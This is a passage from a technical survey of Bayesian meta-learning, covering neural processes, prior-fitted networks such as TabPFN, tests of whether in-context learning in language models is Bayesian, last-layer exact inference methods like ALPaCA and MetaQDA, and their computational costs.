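rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ),  r = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ,  (μ, σ²) = g(x, r)

The encoder turns each support point into a vector, the average of these vectors, r, summarises the support set, and the decoder uses r to output a mean and variance for each query input x. Prediction time for n support points and m query points grows only with n + m. Meta-training repeatedly draws a function, uses a random subset of its points as the support set, and adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise the log-likelihood of the function's points.

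In one experiment, each function was a photograph of a face, mapping a pixel's position to its colour. With 10 random pixels as the support set, the network's mean squared error was 0.039, compared with 0.247 for a Gaussian process. On handwritten digits, the network did better when each new pixel was the one with the highest predicted variance than when pixels were selected at random.

Garnelo and colleagues stress that the method does not implement Bayesian inference directly, because its predictions for different support sets need not come from one prior over functions. Under Bayes' rule, if one imagines a value for an unobserved point, adds it to the support set and predicts again, the new prediction must equal the original one when averaged over the imagined values. A conditional neural process is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

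The network also predicts each query point independently. If a few pixels could belong to either a 3 or an 8, its best prediction is a blurred average of the two. The variance shows which pixels are uncertain, but sampling each one independently does not produce a plausible digit.

### Latent neural processes

*Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) added a random vector z that represents the whole function. The average r determines a Gaussian over z, and the decoder uses the same draw of z to compute every query value, so each draw gives a different coherent function. On one-dimensional curves, the sampled functions differed widely after one support point and were close to the true curve after 100.

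With support set S and query set Q, meta-training maximises

E[log p(Q | z)] − KL(q(z | S, Q) ‖ q(z | S))

where the average is over z drawn from q(z | S, Q). This has the same form as the PLATIPUS objective, with z in place of the starting weights. The exact prior given the support set is intractable, so q(z | S) takes its place. The objective is still a valid lower bound for a model that uses q(z | S) as its prior, but such a model can have priors for different support sets that disagree under Bayes' rule.

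### Underfitting and attention

The average r has a fixed length, which limits how much information it can hold about a large support set. With 1,000 pixels of a face, the conditional neural process had an error of 0.009, the nearest-neighbour method 0.007 and the Gaussian process 0.001. Even with every pixel of a digit in the support set, the conditional neural process could not reproduce the digit exactly. Its advantage came from what it had learned about faces in general, which matters less when most of the picture is already known.

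Later versions use attention to weight the support points separately for each query input, so the relevant points can receive most of the weight. The thesis *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) lists the Attentive Neural Process among the latent-variable models and describes a further class, Gaussian neural processes.

Nguyen and Grover (2022), in *Transformer Neural Processes*, observed that earlier neural processes underfit and that many have likelihoods that are intractable to compute. They used a transformer, a network built from layers of attention, and an autoregressive objective. Such an objective splits the joint probability of the query values by the chain rule:

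p(y₁, …, yₘ | S) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | S, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Because each prediction depends on the values before it, the model can represent correlations between query points without a latent variable. The likelihood is a simple product, but the model has to sample values one at a time. Transformer Neural Processes outperformed all earlier variants on regression, image completion, bandit problems and Bayesian optimisation.

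### Task variables that networks ignore

A network with a random task variable can also reach a low training loss without using the variable's randomness. In *Meta Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, Hayashi and Suzuki (2020) argue that this affects both VERSA and neural processes, and call it the information preference problem. The distribution over the task variable shrinks to almost a single point, or the decoder ignores the variable. Either way, samples no longer represent different explanations of the support set.

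Their argument concerns an objective with an added KL term, which compares the distribution of φ given both the query input x and the support set with the distribution given the support set alone. Averaged over query inputs, this term is

E[KL(p(φ | x, S) ‖ q(φ | S))] = I(φ; x | S) + KL(p(φ | S) ‖ q(φ | S))

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much φ and x reveal about each other. Training lowers the left-hand side and therefore tends to lower I. Hayashi and Suzuki infer that φ also becomes less informative about the label.

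That inference does not hold for the standard hierarchical model. An unlabelled query input carries no information about the task, so we would expect I = 0 there anyway, while φ can still be informative about the label. The collapse has simpler explanations. As the coin example showed, a loss on single predictions may not reward a correct width. And if the decoder receives the average r directly as well as z, it can predict from r alone. Garnelo and colleagues recognised that the role of the latent variable was unclear in an early model of that kind, and *Neural Processes* passes all information about the support set through z.

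Hayashi and Suzuki vary the weight of the penalty in cycles during meta-training to keep the variable in use. When the weight is low, the network can store useful information in φ before the weight rises again. They also replace the KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that one can estimate from samples. They report better few-shot classification, but this does not show whether the distribution over φ is closer to the true posterior.

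### Prior-fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, dispensed with the task variable. Their prior-fitted network, or PFN, is a transformer that takes a support set and a query input and outputs the predictive distribution. Its training tasks are synthetic. The designer chooses a prior in the form of a program that generates datasets, and each training step does the following:

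1. Draw a task from the prior, then draw a dataset from the task.
2. Hide the labels of some examples. The rest form the support set.
3. Change the network's weights to reduce −log q(y | x, S) for the hidden labels.

To see why this leads to Bayesian predictions, write p(y | x, S) for the posterior predictive under the chosen prior. Given x and S, the hidden label has exactly this distribution, so the expected loss is

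E[−log q(y | x, S)] = E[H(p(· | x, S))] + E[KL(p(· | x, S) ‖ q(· | x, S))]

where H is entropy. The entropy does not depend on the network, and the KL term is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive, provided that it can represent it.

VERSA's derivation has the same form, but its tasks come from a finite collection of real data and their prior is unknown, whereas a PFN trains on unlimited tasks drawn from a known prior. Training a PFN also requires only samples, while variational inference requires the joint density of the tasks and data, and Markov chain sampling requires the posterior density up to a constant.

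In the five-observation example, each synthetic dataset would contain six noisy values generated from a mean drawn from N(0, 1), and the network would learn to predict the sixth value from the other five. The correct predictive variance lowers the average NLL by only 0.006, so the network needs very many synthetic datasets to learn it.

The proof describes the minimum of the loss but does not guarantee that training reaches it. For a Gaussian process whose exact predictions have a known formula, Müller and colleagues found predicted means and intervals almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also trained transformers on a known prior and found that they approximated the best possible predictor, but less well as the number of dimensions and prior components grew.

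### Speed and calibration

Müller and colleagues then tried priors for which the posterior predictive has no exact formula. For Gaussian processes with unknown hyperparameters, they compared the PFN with fitting the hyperparameters by optimisation and with NUTS, an automatically tuned form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The PFN was closer to the true posterior predictive than either method. It was also more than 200 times faster than optimisation and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS.

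For Bayesian neural networks, the PFN matched the performance of variational inference while running 1,000 times faster, and that of NUTS while running 10,000 times faster. The networks were small, with two layers and up to 64 hidden units, and each dataset had 100 labelled points. The speed-ups cover only the time per dataset, not the PFN's training, so they matter much more to someone with many datasets that suit the same prior than to someone with one dataset and a new prior.

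On about 20 real tabular datasets, with 30 labelled rows in each test, a PFN whose prior covered many network architectures had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.066 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and 0.089 for a Bayesian neural network fitted by variational inference. The PFN also ranked best on average at separating the two classes. It took 13 seconds to run the whole benchmark, while XGBoost took 21 hours, including hyperparameter tuning. But Müller and colleagues had tuned the PFN's prior on six other real datasets, so the prior was partly based on real data.

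For few-shot images, the PFN was trained on a prior that draws random straight lines as a crude imitation of handwriting. After fine-tuning on 30 real tasks, it was about as accurate as the best earlier methods on the handwritten-character test used in *PACOH*.

A PFN normally returns predictions without a distribution over parameters. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to draw posterior samples of the parameters in models such as generalised linear models. The samples were similar in quality to those from sampling and variational methods. The Bayesian guarantee still applies only to data that the prior describes, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) looks for signs that a table does not fit the prior.

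### TabPFN and the size of the support set

TabPFN applies this method to tabular data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, describes the September 2026 release and gives the limits of earlier versions.

| Release | Rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
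| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) reports a maximum of a million rows with 200 features, or 100,000 rows with 2,000 features. TabPFN-3.5 can handle a million rows and 6,000 features at once.

The support set is now the whole training table, which exposes a weakness of the approach. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that skipping training moves the work to prediction, where each forward pass covers every support row and the computation for attention grows with the square of their number. Above 128,000 rows, doubling the table roughly quadruples the time TabPFN-3.5 takes. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that time grows only linearly with the number of query rows, although some large tables did not fit in the memory of smaller GPUs.

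Caching avoids much of the repeated work. TabPFN-3.5 can process the training rows once, store the intermediate results and then score new rows in well under a second. The first pass still takes a lot of computation, and the stored results take up memory. By default the model also averages eight estimators, each with a different permutation of the dataset, so a prediction takes eight forward passes. A smaller version, TabPFN-3.5-Fast, averages four and runs up to six times faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

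On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 beat a leading system that tunes and combines many models, in a fifth of the time. Its lead of 130 Elo points corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. On a more varied benchmark, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks were still ahead on large tables and on tables whose test rows came from new groups or later dates. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) describes an Amazon model, also trained on synthetic data, that ranked first among single models on TabArena in November.

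Such models can save time on tuning and fitting but be slower at prediction. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that TabPFN took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost. Unlike TabPFN, however, a decision-tree model can discard the training table once fitted. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found Google's TabFM the most accurate at forecasting company earnings, but several tree-based models predicted faster. In *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026), a comparison of 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets, tabular foundation models predicted best overall, but trees and tuned neural networks often did better when prediction time or training resources were limited.

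The quadratic growth hardly matters for a support set of five images, but it becomes a problem when the same approach replaces ordinary training on large datasets.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A large language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Like a PFN, it takes labelled examples and a query and outputs a distribution over answers. Several researchers have therefore proposed that language models perform approximate Bayesian inference. But the proof for PFNs does not apply to language models, because their training text is not a set of independent examples from a known prior.

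Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a necessary condition called the martingale property. For data whose order does not matter, the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Suppose a coin has landed heads in two of three tosses. With a uniform prior on its chance of heads, the probability of heads on the fourth toss is 0.6. If a model generates the fourth toss itself from this prediction, the probability of heads on the fifth should be 4/6 after heads and 3/6 after tails, which averages to 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. If the model's average differs from 0.6, its prediction has changed without any new evidence.

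Generated sequences also show how uncertain the model is about the coin's chance of heads, which a single prediction does not. If the property holds, the share of heads in a very long sequence is a draw from the posterior over that chance. The spread of these shares across many sequences therefore shows the posterior's width, even though the model has no explicit posterior.

Falck and colleagues gave several language models 50 coin tosses and let them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from this range were more common over 100 tosses. With Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra data than Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context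 learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The longer test is hard to pass because small errors accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of breaking the pattern at each step, it would do so at least once in 63% of sequences of 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this problem and kept most of their tests short. They also note that their tasks are small and artificial.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes another difficulty, that rearranging the examples can change a language model's prediction because its output depends on each token's position. The paper's method removes the dependence on order at test time, which takes more computation but no fine-tuning.

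In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much it reduces predictive accuracy. They prove that the expected excess log-loss for one random order equals the excess loss of the prediction averaged over orders, plus a non-negative term, so averaging over orders cannot increase the expected log-loss.

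They then compared two Qwen2.5 models with exact Bayesian predictions. After 256 examples, the models' excess loss was 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible outcomes and 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four. These figures are for predictions mixed with a 1% uniform distribution, which prevents extreme losses. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to one based on observed frequencies alone. That difference was largest with few examples, when observed frequencies give zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred.

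With 256 examples, however, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. The approximation was worse in linear regression with fewer examples. The smaller Qwen model's excess loss was 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 after 100, or 0.669 and 0.318 with two input variables. The models are therefore least Bayesian when data are scarce, which is when good uncertainty estimates matter most for few-shot learning.

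Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with a few independently sampled answers reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning with a loss that penalises it. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. The test involves no new labelled examples, so it measures whether the model's beliefs are consistent, not whether it learns from data as Bayes' rule requires.

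The models tested do not perform exact Bayesian inference, but there is evidence that they approximate it well in some simple tasks. They are well behind the models of late 2026, so the size of the errors may have changed. PFNs have an advantage because the original design omits positional information, which makes its predictions independent of the order of the support set. Order independence does not guarantee Bayesian inference, since a conditional neural process also ignores order and can still make predictions that fit no single prior. A PFN's predictions agree with its prior only to the extent that training has brought the loss close to its minimum.

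## Exact inference in the last layer only

A third approach uses a model for which Bayes' rule has an exact formula, so no network has to be trained to approximate the rule. A neural network learns across tasks to turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and then stays fixed. Only a small final model, usually a linear one, is specific to each task, and only its parameters are uncertain. Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels*, argue that such a model can replace complex meta-learning routines without losing accuracy. Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, were thinking of robots and valued an update that is easier to verify and doesn't require tuning the number of gradient steps.

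### Linear regression with a learned prior

Let f(x) be the d features that the network computes for an input x. The model for one task is

y = φᵀ f(x) + ε

where φ now stands for the last layer's weights and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The prior on φ is a Gaussian with mean m₀ and covariance σ²Λ₀⁻¹. Let the rows of a matrix F be the features of the support inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels. The negative logarithm of likelihood times prior is then, up to a constant,

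[ ‖y − Fφ‖² + (φ − m₀)ᵀ Λ₀ (φ − m₀) ] / 2σ²

This is quadratic in φ, so the posterior is Gaussian. Completing the square gives its covariance, σ²Λ⁻¹, and its mean, m:

Λ = Λ₀ + FᵀF

m = Λ⁻¹ (Λ₀m₀ + Fᵀy)

The posterior predictive for a new input x is a Gaussian with mean mᵀf(x) and variance

σ² [ 1 + f(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ f(x) ]

The 1 accounts for noise. The other term comes from uncertainty about the weights and is large when the support set has little data in the direction of f(x).

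Meta-training learns Λ₀, which, unlike the prior implied by MAML's gradient steps, stays the same for every support set.

The five-observation example has a single feature that always equals 1, with σ² = 1, m₀ = 0 and Λ₀ = 1. F is then a column of five ones, so Λ = 1 + 5 = 6 and m = 6/6 = 1. The predictive variance is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6, as before.

Inverting Λ takes time proportional to d³. When observations arrive one at a time, the learner can update the inverse directly. Writing f for the new input's features and starting q at Λ₀m₀, the update is

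Λ⁻¹ ← Λ⁻¹ − (Λ⁻¹ f fᵀ Λ⁻¹) / (1 + fᵀ Λ⁻¹ f)

q ← q + f y,  m = Λ⁻¹ q

This takes time proportional to d². For 128 features, d² is about 16,000 and d³ is about 2.1 million. In the example, the posterior variance falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, while the mean becomes 0.10, 0.33, 0.53, 0.72 and then 1. The order of the observations does not affect the final result.

The formula for Λ contains the inputs but not the labels, so the posterior variance in the example would be 1/6 even if the five observations were −50, 0, 10, 40 and 100. When the noise variance is fixed, labels that contradict the model cannot increase the posterior variance.

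### ALPaCA

Harrison and colleagues called their version ALPaCA. In each round of meta-training, it draws a task, takes a random number of the task's points as the support set and computes the posterior with the formula. It then updates m₀, Λ₀ and the feature network together to reduce the negative log-likelihood of the remaining points. Gradients pass through the formula, as in NIW-Meta. Varying the size of the support set trains the features to work with different amounts of data.

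On sine waves with varying amplitude and phase, ALPaCA with 16 features estimated almost the whole wave well from one point, and after five points its predicted variance was close to zero. As a control, Harrison and colleagues trained the network without conditioning on support sets and applied the same formula to its last layer. The control's variance also shrank as points arrived, but its predictions were wrong, so an exact posterior does not protect against unsuitable features.

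ALPaCA had a lower squared error than MAML on the sine waves for every size of support set, with the largest gap at a single point. Harrison and colleagues also judged its intervals to be well calibrated on a harder step-function problem, but they relied on plots and did not report a calibration error.

ALPaCA's weakest results came from a driving simulator in which pairs of people had to swap lanes, where its accuracy improved more slowly than on the other problems. Harrison and colleagues suggest that this is because the data often have two peaks, one for driving straight on and one for changing lanes, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. They acknowledge that PLATIPUS and Bayesian MAML can represent such distributions, but consider ALPaCA's faster and more data-efficient updates more important in many robotics applications.

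Harrison and colleagues assumed that the noise variance was known, but *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019) lists it among the quantities that meta-training learns. The paper also points out that ALPaCA assumes the same input distribution in every task and so cannot use the inputs to help identify the task.

### Gaussian processes with a learned kernel

Bayesian linear regression is a special case of a Gaussian process, in which a kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between a function's values at two inputs. With a prior mean of zero, the kernel for the linear model is σ² f(x)ᵀ Λ₀⁻¹ f(x′). For any kernel, the predicted function value at a new input has

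mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

where K holds the kernel values for all pairs of support inputs and k* those between the new input and the support inputs. In the five-observation example, every kernel value is 1, and the formulas again give a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6. The matrix to invert now has one row per support point instead of one per feature, which suits small support sets and allows kernels that correspond to infinitely many features.

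Patacchiola and colleagues apply a standard kernel to the outputs of a neural network and call the method deep kernel transfer. For each training task, they adjust the kernel and the network to increase the log-evidence of all its labels, from the support and query sets together:

log p(y | inputs) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C + constant

where C is the kernel matrix for the task's inputs plus the noise variance on its diagonal. The first term rewards fit, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. This is the exact value of the integral over a task's parameters that MAML replaces with a single point.

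The table gives squared errors for noisy sine waves with five support points. In the extended test, inputs went up to 10, but in training they only went up to 5.

| Method | Same range | Extended range |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, one step | 2.76 | 8.45 |
| ALPaCA | 0.14 | 5.92 |
| Deep kernel trained on each task alone, spectral | 2.08 | 4.11 |
| Deep kernel transfer, radial basis function | 1.38 | 2.61 |
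| Deep kernel transfer, spectral | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Much of the advantage comes from the choice of kernel. The spectral kernel is a sum of cosine terms, so it suits periodic functions before any learning. With the more general radial basis function kernel, deep kernel transfer did worse than ALPaCA within the training range. Training the spectral kernel on each task alone also failed, so the best result required both a suitable kernel and transfer between tasks. The comparison with ALPaCA is less exact, because Patacchiola and colleagues describe its figures as coming from a similar task.

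Their evidence about uncertainty in regression is mostly visual. In a test of estimating head tilt from photographs, they covered 95% of one image. The prediction stayed close to the true value, and its variance became large.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

A Gaussian process gives trustworthy intervals only if its prior suits the functions it models, and maximising the evidence does not guarantee such a prior. Yuan and Doan (2024), in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, add coverage as a constraint on meta-training. Their method, Trust-Bayes, optimises an objective such as the evidence over priors whose intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The intervals extend a fixed number of standard deviations on each side of the mean. The constraint applies before and after the support set arrives, because a robot may have to act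 safely before it has any data.

The true coverage is unknown, so Trust-Bayes uses a lower bound computed from n training tasks:

(1 − 2γ) [ ĉ − √(log(2/γ) Σᵢ(1/tᵢ) / 2n²) − √(log(2/γ) / 2n) ]

Here ĉ is the observed coverage, tᵢ is the number of evaluation points in task i, and γ is the value up to 0.5 that gives the highest bound. Even with perfect observed coverage and unlimited points per task, 100 tasks can certify at most 82% coverage. Certifying 90% takes about 360 tasks, and 95% takes about 1,600.

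The guarantee averages over tasks and inputs, so intervals could still fail often on one unusual task. It also assumes that observations have no separate noise. The proof treats the prior as fixed, but training selects the prior using the same data on which the bound is checked. A strict guarantee would require checking the chosen prior on fresh tasks.

### Why classification breaks the formula

The exact formulas need Gaussian noise, but the likelihood of a class label is a sigmoid or softmax function of the model's output, so neither the posterior nor the evidence has a closed form. Sampling or variational inference can approximate the posterior, but Patacchiola and colleagues object that this brings back an inner loop for every task.

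They treat classification as regression instead. For each class, a Gaussian process is trained to predict +1 for members and −1 for non-members. A sigmoid turns the predicted mean into a score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. This restores the closed formula but discards the predictive variance, so a mean of 0.5 gives a score of 0.62 whether the variance is tiny or large. Even a mean of 1, the target for members, gives only 0.73, so the raw scores are not natural probabilities.

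On 5-way 1-shot tests, deep kernel transfer reached 63.37% accuracy on bird species and 49.73% on miniImageNet, 7.3 and 4.3 points above MAML in the same framework. Its expected calibration error on the birds was 0.026, but MAML and prototypical networks, which compare a query with the average of each class, had lower errors. With five examples per class, its error fell to 0.011, and only prototypical networks had a lower one.

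Patacchiola and colleagues measured these errors after temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a single number, fitted for each method on 3,000 other tasks. The scaling removes much of the general over- or underconfidence, and since the Gaussian process's variance never enters the scores, the test is weak evidence for the quality of its posterior.

Snell and Zemel keep a classification likelihood and add random auxiliary variables that make it Gaussian once their values are known. The sampler can then alternate between exact updates, though it still has to iterate. *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2023) also builds on deep kernels but uses a different replacement for the softmax.

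### MetaQDA

Another solution is to model the features of each class instead of the labels. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) starts from quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian to each class and assigns a query to the class that makes its features most probable. Quadratic discriminant analysis usually fails with few examples, because one image gives no information about a covariance. The paper's method, MetaQDA, learns a normal-inverse-Wishart prior over each class's mean and covariance, whose posterior has a closed form.

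The prior has a centre m, a scale matrix S and two numbers, κ and ν, that act like counts of earlier observations. For a class with n support images whose features average x̄, the update is

κ′ = κ + n,  ν′ = ν + n,  m′ = (κm + n x̄) / (κ + n)

S′ = S + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + [κn / (κ + n)] (x̄ − m)(x̄ − m)ᵀ

(The paper's printed formula for m′ omits the κ before m.) Averaging over the unknown mean and covariance turns each class's Gaussian into a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. The t distribution's width, unlike ALPaCA's variance, depends on how scattered the examples are.

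The feature network is trained beforehand and stays fixed, so meta-training adjusts only the prior, by gradient descent through these formulas. On 1-shot miniImageNet, MetaQDA reached 56.41% with a four-layer network and 67.83% with a much larger one. On the larger network's features, a linear classifier reached 64.93% and MetaQDA with a hand-chosen prior reached 63.79%. In the 5-shot test on the small network, accuracy was 34.45% without a prior and 72.64% with the learned one.

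Zhang and colleagues also compared the full posterior with a version that keeps only the most probable mean and covariance. The table gives the expected calibration error on 1-shot miniImageNet, before and after temperature scaling.

| Classifier | Small network, before | Small network, after | Large network, before | Large network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.332 | 0.049 |
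| MetaQDA, most probable values | 0.080 | 0.028 | 0.312 | 0.039 |
| MetaQDA, full posterior | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.307 | 0.027 |

Before temperature scaling, the full posterior nearly halved the error on the small network. It hardly helped on the large network, where temperature scaling made a far greater difference. Exact inference about the classifier evidently did not correct a problem that came with the larger network's features.

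MetaQDA has a separate posterior for each class, so it can add classes without retraining. In a test that grew from 60 classes to 100, its accuracy fell from 59.57% to 35.78%, while the accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest class average fell from 46.62% to 32.26%.

### Linear dynamical systems

*PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, from September 2026, applies exact regression to systems whose state changes at each time step by

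xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + noise

The task is to find the matrix A from a short record. The state itself serves as the feature vector, so there is no feature network. The prior has a mean matrix W and a covariance V that all rows of A share. If X holds the observed states and Y the states one step later, the posterior covariance and mean are

V′ = (V⁻¹ + XXᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

M = (YXᵀ/σ² + WV⁻¹) V′

The paper motivates its training objective with a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

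expected loss ≤ observed loss + [KL(posterior ‖ prior) + log(1/δ)] / (λT) + λv/2

where T is the length of the record, λ is between 0 and 1, and v limits how much the loss can fluctuate. Most earlier bounds of this kind for meta-learning assume independent observations. This one allows each state to depend on the previous one.

Training minimises the observed loss plus the KL divergence divided by T, rather than the bound itself, and adds three penalties to keep the prior well behaved. Because the posterior is exact, the variational bound has no gap, and the first two terms add up to the negative log-evidence divided by T. Apart from the penalties, the objective is therefore ordinary empirical Bayes.

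This makes one of the paper's results puzzling. On stable systems with 50 state variables, the squared error in A was 0.21 for the full method and 1.22 for a variant labelled empirical Bayes. Removing any one penalty raised the error to at most 0.22, so the difference must come from the combined effect of the penalties or from other details of training.

The method also did better than the other baselines on these systems. Ridge regression towards the average training system had an error of 0.67, and a MAML-style method 14.9. But this method used an average of only 1.35 steps from each new record, with the length chosen by a validation procedure. Two steps give information about A in at most two of 50 directions, so nearly all of the estimate came from the prior. The training and test systems must have been very similar. With the stated prior variance of 0.5 per entry, any method would still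 have an expected squared error of about 1,200 after two steps, so the description does not match the reported results.

On unstable systems with ten variables, two baselines estimated A more accurately than the new method but had enormous five-step prediction errors, because small errors compounded at each step. On brain scans with 200 regions, the new method's five-step error was 123.7, against 125.9 for the ridge baseline, with standard deviations above 200 across only 14 test windows. All these results measure the accuracy of the posterior mean, not whether V′ gives intervals with the right coverage.

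### Uncertainty in the features

The main objection to this approach is that the posterior is exact only if the features are right. Every method in this section that uses a feature network treats the network's weights as known. If two networks fit the training tasks equally well but would generalise differently to a new task, the formula uses only one, so the predictive variance doesn't include the difference between their predictions.

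Patacchiola and colleagues reply that although each task has few examples, the tasks together have enough to determine the shared weights without overfitting. Ravi and Beatson make the same argument for a point estimate of the shared prior. It is reasonable when there are many varied tasks, but less so when there are few. In the dynamical-systems paper, increasing the number of training systems from 5 to 100 reduced the error in A by about 90%, even though the prior was the only thing to learn. The paper's theory does not predict how many tasks are enough.

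Training on more tasks also improves only the features that those tasks require. Amit and Meir's pixel-swapping tasks needed changes in the early layers, which a last-layer method cannot make. If the network gives two inputs identical features, the model assigns probability 1 to their function values being equal, whatever the support set contains. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes design choices to reduce this problem, called feature collapse, in a model of biological data. The model's features are learned from synthetic tasks based on a theory, not from the data it will be applied to.

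## Where the computing time and memory go

The extra work of producing several models, or a distribution over them, makes Bayesian meta-learners look too expensive for rapid inference, but much depends on when the work happens. Meta-training happens once, adaptation once for each new task and prediction once for each query. If a trained learner will face N tasks with q queries each, the average cost of a task is

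T/N + A + qP

where T is the cost of meta-training, A the cost of adapting to one task and P the cost of one prediction. A large T hardly matters to someone with a million tasks, and a large P hardly matters with only five queries.

The table lists the main uses of computing time and memory for each method. K is the number of gradient steps, M the number of models, particles or draws in the final average, J the number of weight draws per step, n the number of support examples and d the number of features. A "gradient" means one forward and one backward pass over the support set, which together usually take about as long as three forward passes.

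| Method | Meta-training, for each task | Adaptation | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | K gradients, then back through all K steps | K gradients | 1 pass |
| LLAMA | As MAML, plus determinants of the curvature | K gradients | 1 pass |
| Bayesian MAML | MK gradients and M²K kernel terms, then back through them | MK gradients, M²K kernel terms | M passes |
| PLATIPUS | K steps from one draw, then back through them | 1 + MK gradients | M passes |
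| Amortised Bayesian meta-learning | JK gradients, then back through all K steps | JK gradients | M passes |
| NIW-Meta | K noisy gradient steps, with no path back | JK gradients | M passes |
| VERSA | One pass forward and back | One pass over the support set | One feature pass, M small classifiers |
| Neural processes | One pass forward and back | One pass over the support set | One decoder pass per draw |
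| Prior-fitted networks | One pass forward and back, on synthetic tasks | One pass, with attention growing as n² | One pass that attends to n examples |
| ALPaCA | Back through a formula | One pass, then d² operations per example | One feature pass, d² operations |
| Deep kernel transfer | Back through a formula | One pass, then n³ operations | One feature pass, n² operations |
| MetaQDA | Back through a formula, with fixed features | One pass, then a formula per class | One feature pass, a formula per class |

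### Counting gradients and forward passes

Ravi and Beatson's amortised Bayesian meta-learning adapts to a new image task in ten gradient steps and draws five sets of weights for each step. It therefore computes 50 gradients, compared with ten for MAML with ten steps. The techniques that reduce noise in those gradients also double the operations in a forward pass, so adaptation takes closer to ten times as much computation as MAML than five. To make predictions, the learner averages over ten draws of the weights, so each query image needs ten forward passes instead of one.

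Each 5-way 1-shot task in the experiments had 75 query images. If one unit is one image's forward pass through the network, adaptation takes 750 units (10 steps × 5 draws × 5 support images × 3 passes per gradient), and prediction takes another 750 (75 query images × 10 passes each). MAML needs 150 units for adaptation and 75 for prediction. Even before the doubling, the Bayesian learner does 6.7 times as much arithmetic on the whole task.

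The time does not rise in proportion, because a GPU processes many images at once. Five copies of five support images make a batch of 25, no larger than an ordinary support set in the 5-shot test. Ravi and Beatson found that the copying added little to the running time. The ten steps must run one after another, but so must MAML's. Batching keeps the added time small only while the processor has spare capacity. On a small embedded chip, or with hundreds of support images, the extra work would add much more to the running time.

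PLATIPUS computes one gradient at the learned mean to shift the starting distribution, then separately adapts each model it samples from that distribution. Ten models with ten steps each therefore need 101 gradients. An eleventh model adds ten more gradients and one forward pass per query. In amortised Bayesian meta-learning, an eleventh model adds only the forward passes, because adaptation has already produced a distribution to sample from.

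The PLATIPUS models do not depend on one another, so they can adapt in parallel, but each needs its own copy of the weights in memory. Amortised Bayesian meta-learning instead stores one mean and one variance per weight, no matter how many draws it makes.

### How the work grows with the number of particles

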